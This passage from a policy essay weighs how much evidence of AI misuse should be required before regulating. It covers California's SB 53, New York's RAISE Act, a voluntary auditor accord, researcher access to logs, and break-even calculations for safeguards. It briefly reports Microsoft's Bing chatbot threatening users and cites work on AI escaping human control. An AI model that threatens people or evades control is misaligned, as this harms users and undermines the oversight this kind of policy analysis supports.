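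SB 53 comes closer than the other rules to accounting for what the AI added. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Neither exclusion tests whether the harm would have happened without the model. The first depends only on whether information was available, so it has the same weakness as OpenAI's defence in the Florida case. It is also unclear how it would apply to a plan that a chatbot assembles from public facts, like the one GAO's investigators obtained. The second falls short because a model can contribute materially to an attack that would have succeeded without it.

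The reports can contain very little detail. According to the statute as published by Counsel Stack, they must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could provide all four without including a log, the model's version or any comparison with other tools.

California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services can share reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The public will get less, because the yearly summary that the office must produce from 2027 will include only anonymised, combined information.

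A low number of reports could mean that few incidents happened or that developers didn't report them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its objection is sound. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, which helps a little, but they can report only what they can see.

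### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments bring the law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet produced any evidence.

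Developers will report critical safety incidents to New York's Department of Financial Services, which may also approve federal rules as an alternative reporting standard (Davis Polk). A new office in the department can write detailed rules, which is the most promising difference from California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If its powers allow it, the office could ask for the model's version, the step the AI helped with and the other tools the person had. This would make each report much more useful, although the office would still receive very few.

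### The auditors

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives the findings.

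The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor could therefore start work before the company has settled the standards the auditor is supposed to check. Each company will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by the end of January (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

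Auditors could still find important problems that no incident report would reveal. An auditor who checked whether the filters covered every route into the model might have found the gap in Anthropic's biological filters much sooner.

An auditor who confirms that every filter is running still doesn't know whether the filters prevent harm. To find out, the auditor would have to run trials, follow blocked users to other models or collect data from victims, and the accord doesn't require any of this. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Its board sees the findings, but neither Mascellino nor Stan mentions a duty to publish them. A company could reduce doubts about independence by publishing the auditor's instructions and a summary written by the auditor.

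### Letting researchers use the logs

Outsiders mostly see only the cases of misuse that AI companies choose to publish. In a secure research system, vetted researchers could analyse a company's logs on its own computers and take away only totals. They could then work out how much misuse the company misses, which outsiders can't learn from published cases.

In an invented example, a company handles 100 million conversations in a month. Its classifiers flag 10,000 of them, and reviewers confirm 6,000 as misuse. Researchers then draw a random sample of 20,000 conversations that the classifiers did not flag, and find 2 cases of misuse. The estimated number of missed cases is

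(2 ÷ 20,000) × 100 million = 10,000.

The classifiers therefore caught about 6,000 of 16,000 cases, or 38%. The sample contained only two cases, so the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 83%. A larger sample, repeated every six months, could show whether a rise in recorded misuse came from better detection, which Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts could not show.

The privacy objection is serious. In this example, reviewers would read 19,998 conversations from people who had done nothing wrong, some of them about illness, money or family. Removing names helps only partly, because people identify themselves in what they write. An AI model could read the sample first and pass only suspicious conversations to the reviewers, which would protect most users. But if it missed the same cases as the company's classifiers, the estimate of missed misuse would be too low.

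Logs of successful misuse are also dangerous, because they can contain harmful instructions and show what gets past the filters. Only a few people should therefore have full access, and researchers should publish totals instead of examples. This makes their findings harder to check, but a second vetted team could repeat the analysis inside the same system.

Researchers can't use logs that a company has deleted, but keeping every log makes the company a tempting target for thieves. Keeping only flagged conversations is a poor compromise, because it discards the evidence of what the filters missed. A company could instead keep flagged conversations and a small random sample of the rest for a fixed period.

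Logs are much more informative when researchers can link them to harm. For the fake dating apps, Anthropic and the payment companies could send their records to the same secure system, and researchers could calculate the losses without any company seeing another's data.

### Reviewing cases together

Police, victims and AI companies often hold different evidence about the same case. After the Las Vegas explosion, police and OpenAI could together have compared the driver's journal with the company's record of ChatGPT's answers, and asked explosives specialists whether he could have caused the explosion without those answers.

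Reviewers should pick some cases at random from a list of known ones. If they choose only the most striking, their findings may not apply to the rest. Reviewing a few dozen randomly chosen cases could give a rough idea of how often AI seems to have made a difference, which thousands of news reports can't provide.

Prosecutors might object that publishing a review could prejudice a trial, so some reviews would have to wait for years. Companies might refuse to cooperate for fear of lawsuits. In aviation, American law addresses this problem by barring the use of crash investigators' official reports in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI could encourage honesty without protecting companies from responsibility, if victims could still obtain the underlying logs through the courts.

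### Keeping trial teams ready

A permanent trial team would shorten the delay between a model's release and the trial results. It could keep a laboratory, a safe set of tasks, ethics approval and a written analysis plan in place, and start as soon as a new model was ready. The trial itself might still take eight weeks, but the team could avoid most of the months of planning and publish the main result soon after the last session.

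The team would need new volunteers for each trial, because people who have spent eight weeks in a laboratory are no longer novices. Two trials a year the size of Active Site's would need about 300 people. The team would also need early access to models without their safeguards, which creates a security risk. Running the models on supervised computers that can't copy them would reduce that risk, but AI companies would have to agree to this or governments would have to require it.

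### Protecting people who share evidence

Employees may be the first to notice that a company has left something out of a report. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report safety risks or legal violations, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Reports made through that channel reach managers, but outside evaluators may not hear about them.

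A dispute at OpenAI shows how contact with evaluators can go wrong. In October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

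The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. OpenAI did not specify what information it believed they had mishandled, so it is unclear from the public accounts who is right.

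A company has legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses and users' private data, and an evaluator doesn't need all of them. Before an investigation starts, the company and the evaluator could agree in writing what staff may share, who decides in doubtful cases, and how an employee can appeal to someone outside the company. If the company later dismissed an employee for sharing information, either side could use the agreement to show whether the employee had followed the rules.

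## How much evidence should be required before acting?

Better reporting and faster trials will take years to produce results, and companies will release many more models in the meantime. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a serious threat. The report makes no policy recommendations, and people who accept this description of the dilemma still disagree about what to do.

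### Asking for evidence of marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to reduce the uncertainty about a particular kind of misuse, and show that the marginal risk is large enough to matter, before policymakers consider further measures against it. One reason is that restrictions have drawbacks. Developers who have published a model's weights can't monitor or block what other people do with it, so they might be unable to obey a law that held them responsible for every later use. Restrictions could also take away some of the benefits of open models, such as research that requires the weights, or work on medical records that a hospital can't send to an AI company.

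Another reason for caution is that striking claims about AI can turn out to be baseless. MIT, for example, took down a paper about "AI-driven" ransomware. A government that had relied on that paper might have spent money on the wrong defences.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. He said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both men as members of a broad coalition that it criticises.

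Policymakers can ask for evidence of marginal risk without waiting for people to be harmed. Newsom also commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommends focusing on marginal risk but counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence. The report points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. It also recommends policies that would produce more evidence, including public disclosure by AI companies, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful events.

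The effects of AI are harder to predict than the nuclear comparison suggests. Physicists can calculate the force of an explosion, but the effect of a chatbot depends on what people manage to do with it. In the Active Site laboratory trial, experts and experienced forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed.

Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk would not be enough to decide whether to release a model, because the decision also depends on the benefits of release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh the two.

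### When companies control the evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, or that companies would rather not discuss. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could not learn from the incident. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it broke apart on the tenth.

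They also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research as a way to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but a weaker guide to the facts about AI. By 1965, the date of one of their tobacco quotations, the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. No comparable body of evidence shows that AI has made biological attacks more likely. Bommasani and colleagues use the same two industries as case studies, but say they aren't suggesting that AI companies have the same motives.

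Missing evidence might show that a danger exists or that it doesn't. AI companies have reasons to play down harm, but also to exaggerate what their models can do, as Anthropic's threat reports show. Companies' control over the evidence is therefore a better reason to make them disclose it than to assume the worst.

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include model registration for powerful systems,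 independent risk assessments and whistleblower protections.

They call the downside of one such rule, registration, "practically negligible", since it is mainly some unnecessary paperwork. This is plausible for registration, but less so for independent assessments that include human trials, or for monitoring how people use a model.

### Acting provisionally

Anthropic applied its stricter biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 before it had determined whether the model needed them. It said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model fell below the threshold for requiring them. It aimed the safeguards at extended help with weapons, not at single facts that anyone can look up, and accepted that they would sometimes block legitimate requests.

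OpenAI made a similar choice for ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated its safeguards as a precaution. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible".

A company can take this approach quickly because it needs nobody else's agreement, but extending it to a whole industry is harder. In a post about the third version of its safety policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic describes biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were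 ambiguous and came after more powerful models were available. The company concludes that this uncertainty justifies its own precautions but makes "a weak external case" for action by all AI companies.

Blocked users may switch to a rival's model, which limits what provisional safeguards can achieve. Competition could also tempt a company to drop its safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic has committed to keep at least these protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. But Anthropic writes the policy and can revise it, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by July.

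### A worked decision

In an invented example, a safeguard costs 10 units a year. If a certain threat is real, it causes 1,000 units of harm a year, and the safeguard would halve that. The safeguard is worth adopting if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost, which means that the probability of the threat being real must be above

yearly cost ÷ harm prevented each year if the threat is real.

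Here that is 10 ÷ 500, or 2%. Someone who thinks there is a 95% chance that the threat doesn't exist should still adopt the safeguard.

The break-even probability rises if attackers can go elsewhere or the safeguard also blocks useful work.

| Situation | Yearly cost | Harm prevented if the threat is real | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| Displacement undoes half the benefit | 10 | 250 | 4% |
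| Safeguard also blocks work worth 40 units | 50 | 500 | 10% |
| Both | 50 | 250 | 20% |

If displacement undid the whole benefit, no probability would be high enough.

Being able to learn more before deciding can also change how much evidence is required. Suppose a free study will show within a year whether the threat is real. If the company can switch the original safeguard off at any time, the break-even probability for using it during that year is still 2%, because the company risks 10 units to prevent a possible loss of 500 and can keep or drop the safeguard when the results arrive.

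Now suppose that adopting the safeguard commits the company to paying for it for ten years. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, the expected net benefits over the ten years are

- act now: 5,000*p* − 100;
- wait a year, then act only if the threat is real: *p* × 9 × (500 − 10) = 4,410*p*.

Acting now is better than waiting for the study only if *p* is above about 17%. If *p* is between 2% and 17%, the safeguard is still worth having, but it is better to wait.

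The 17% figure applies only if the company can still add the safeguard later. If the safeguard has to go into a model before the company publishes its weights, waiting until after publication means never adopting it, and the break-even probability falls back to 2%. The company could also delay publication for a year, which would keep both options open, but everyone would go without the model's benefits for that year.

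Studies take time and money, and they may not give an answer. There is much less reason to wait for a trial if its result is likely to be as ambiguous as the result of the trial Anthropic supported.

### When the numbers are guesses

This method has a weakness, which is that nobody may know the probability or size of the harm. Suppose one expert puts the threat's probability at 1% and its harm at 100 units a year, and another puts them at 10% and 10,000 units. The safeguard, which halves the harm, has an expected benefit of 0.5 units on the first estimate and 500 on the second. It costs 10 units, so it is worth adopting only if the second estimate is used. For rare attacks, the evidence may not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

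Advocates can also get the answer they want by imagining a worse disaster. If the harm were a million units a year, the break-even probability would be 0.002%, and almost any frightening story would justify the safeguard. Opponents can get theirs by treating a small probability as zero.

Some researchers therefore avoid probabilities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which concerns AI systems that escape human control, recommends setting priorities by how severe and plausible a risk is and whether safeguards are available. This avoids false precision, but it can hide disagreement, because one person may call a 1% risk plausible and another may reserve the word for a 20% risk.

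The calculation is still useful if people work out the break-even probability before they argue about the actual probability. If every credible estimate lies between 5% and 30%, nobody needs a better estimate to adopt a safeguard that breaks even at 2%. If the safeguard breaks even at 20%, the disagreement affects the decision, and a study could be worth paying for.

It also shows that a more accurate classifier can strengthen the case for acting, even without better evidence about attackers. In the last row of the table, cutting the blocked work from 40 units to 20 would lower the break-even probability from 20% to 12%. A company can measure how much legitimate work it blocks far more easily than it can estimate the chance of a biological attack.

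### The real disagreements

The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 article in which Bommasani and others demand a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", which leaves room for lighter measures. Both groups want more disclosure and incident reporting, and California's SB 53, passed after the veto of SB 1047, consists largely of such requirements. The harder cases fall between these lighter measures and highly committal policy, such as a law that requires every company to run a biological classifier, or one that delays a release until a trial has finished.

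The consequences of waiting depend on the type of misuse. Fraud happens every day, so a government that waits a year allows another year of losses but can also collect a year of data. A year without a biological attack provides almost no evidence about the risk, and the first clear evidence might be the attack itself. It is therefore reasonable to require measured harm before imposing an expensive rule against fraud, because that harm can be measured, but requiring it for biological attacks means not acting until one has happened.

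The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the evidence puts the probability of a threat somewhere between 1% and 10%, and a safeguard is worth adopting only if the probability is above 2%. The safeguard's supporters can't prove that the probability is above 2%, and the company can't prove that it is below 2%, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses.

*Regulating AI* (2026) describes a version of the precautionary principle under which those who promote a technology would have to show that its benefits justify its spread. Applied strictly, this could block models whose benefits become clear only after people start using them. Under a more practical rule, each side would provide the evidence it can best obtain. An AI company has the logs and the model without its safeguards, so it should have to test what the model adds to what people can do without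 it. People who want a ban should have to show that it would work.

Reversibility does not clearly favour either side. A government can lift a restriction, though a small developer that closed because of it may not reopen. Publishing weights is harder to undo, since nobody can recall the copies. This is a strong reason to test an open model before release, but a weaker one if equally capable weights are already public.

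### Different proof for different measures

The EU's principle of proportionality offers a way to match a measure to the evidence for it. It requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) applies these conditions to the tests that regulators can demand of AI companies. A test must provide meaningful information about the risk, be no more burdensome than any equally effective alternative, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its value.

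They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are worrying or inconclusive. For hacking, a regulator could begin with a test that shows a model where the flawed code is. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to find and exploit flaws in the real world, while one that passes needs a more realistic test. Cheap tests can therefore show that weak models are unlikely to pose this risk, but the strongest models now pass many of them, so the disagreement over whether to require expensive evidence remains for those models.

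The same reasoning can extend from tests to other measures, with stronger proof required where a mistake would do more damage.

| Measure | Proof that would suit it | Main cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | A confirmed capability or attempt, with the uncertainty stated | False alarms, and less trust in the next warning |
| Reversible safeguard | A plausible route to serious harm, and an expected benefit above the cost | Blocked legitimate work until the company corrects it |
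| Ban | Substantial marginal risk, and evidence that the ban would work and a milder measure would not | Lost research, competition and other benefits |
| Legal liability | Evidence about what caused a particular harm | Punishing a company for harm it did not cause, or leaving a victim without compensation |

A warning needs the least evidence of any response, but it should claim no more than that evidence supports. ESET could have warned that software like PromptLock was possible without implying that criminals had built it.

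A reversible safeguard should have a review date and a plan for measuring its effects. Otherwise it can become permanent by default, because a manager who removes it will get the blame if something goes wrong, while nobody will notice the research the safeguard prevented.

A ban should require evidence that it can work, as well as evidence of harm. Kapoor and colleagues found clear harm from sexual images made without consent, but concluded that stopping the spread of the underlying image models was generally not feasible, since many can run on a phone or laptop. They supported a narrower crackdown that had a realistic chance of working, aimed at models tailored to make such images and at distribution of the images.

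Liability differs from the other measures because it concerns an event that has already happened. A civil court typically asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If group data were the only evidence, AI would have to more than double the success rate of attacks to meet that standard, because only then does the earlier formula, (RR − 1) / RR, attribute more than half of the successful assisted attacks to AI. A safeguard may be worth adopting against a threat that has only a 2% chance of being real, but that probability would not normally be enough to win a lawsuit claiming that a chatbot caused someone's death. A company can therefore be right to add a safeguard after an attack even if a court rightly finds that the company did not cause it.
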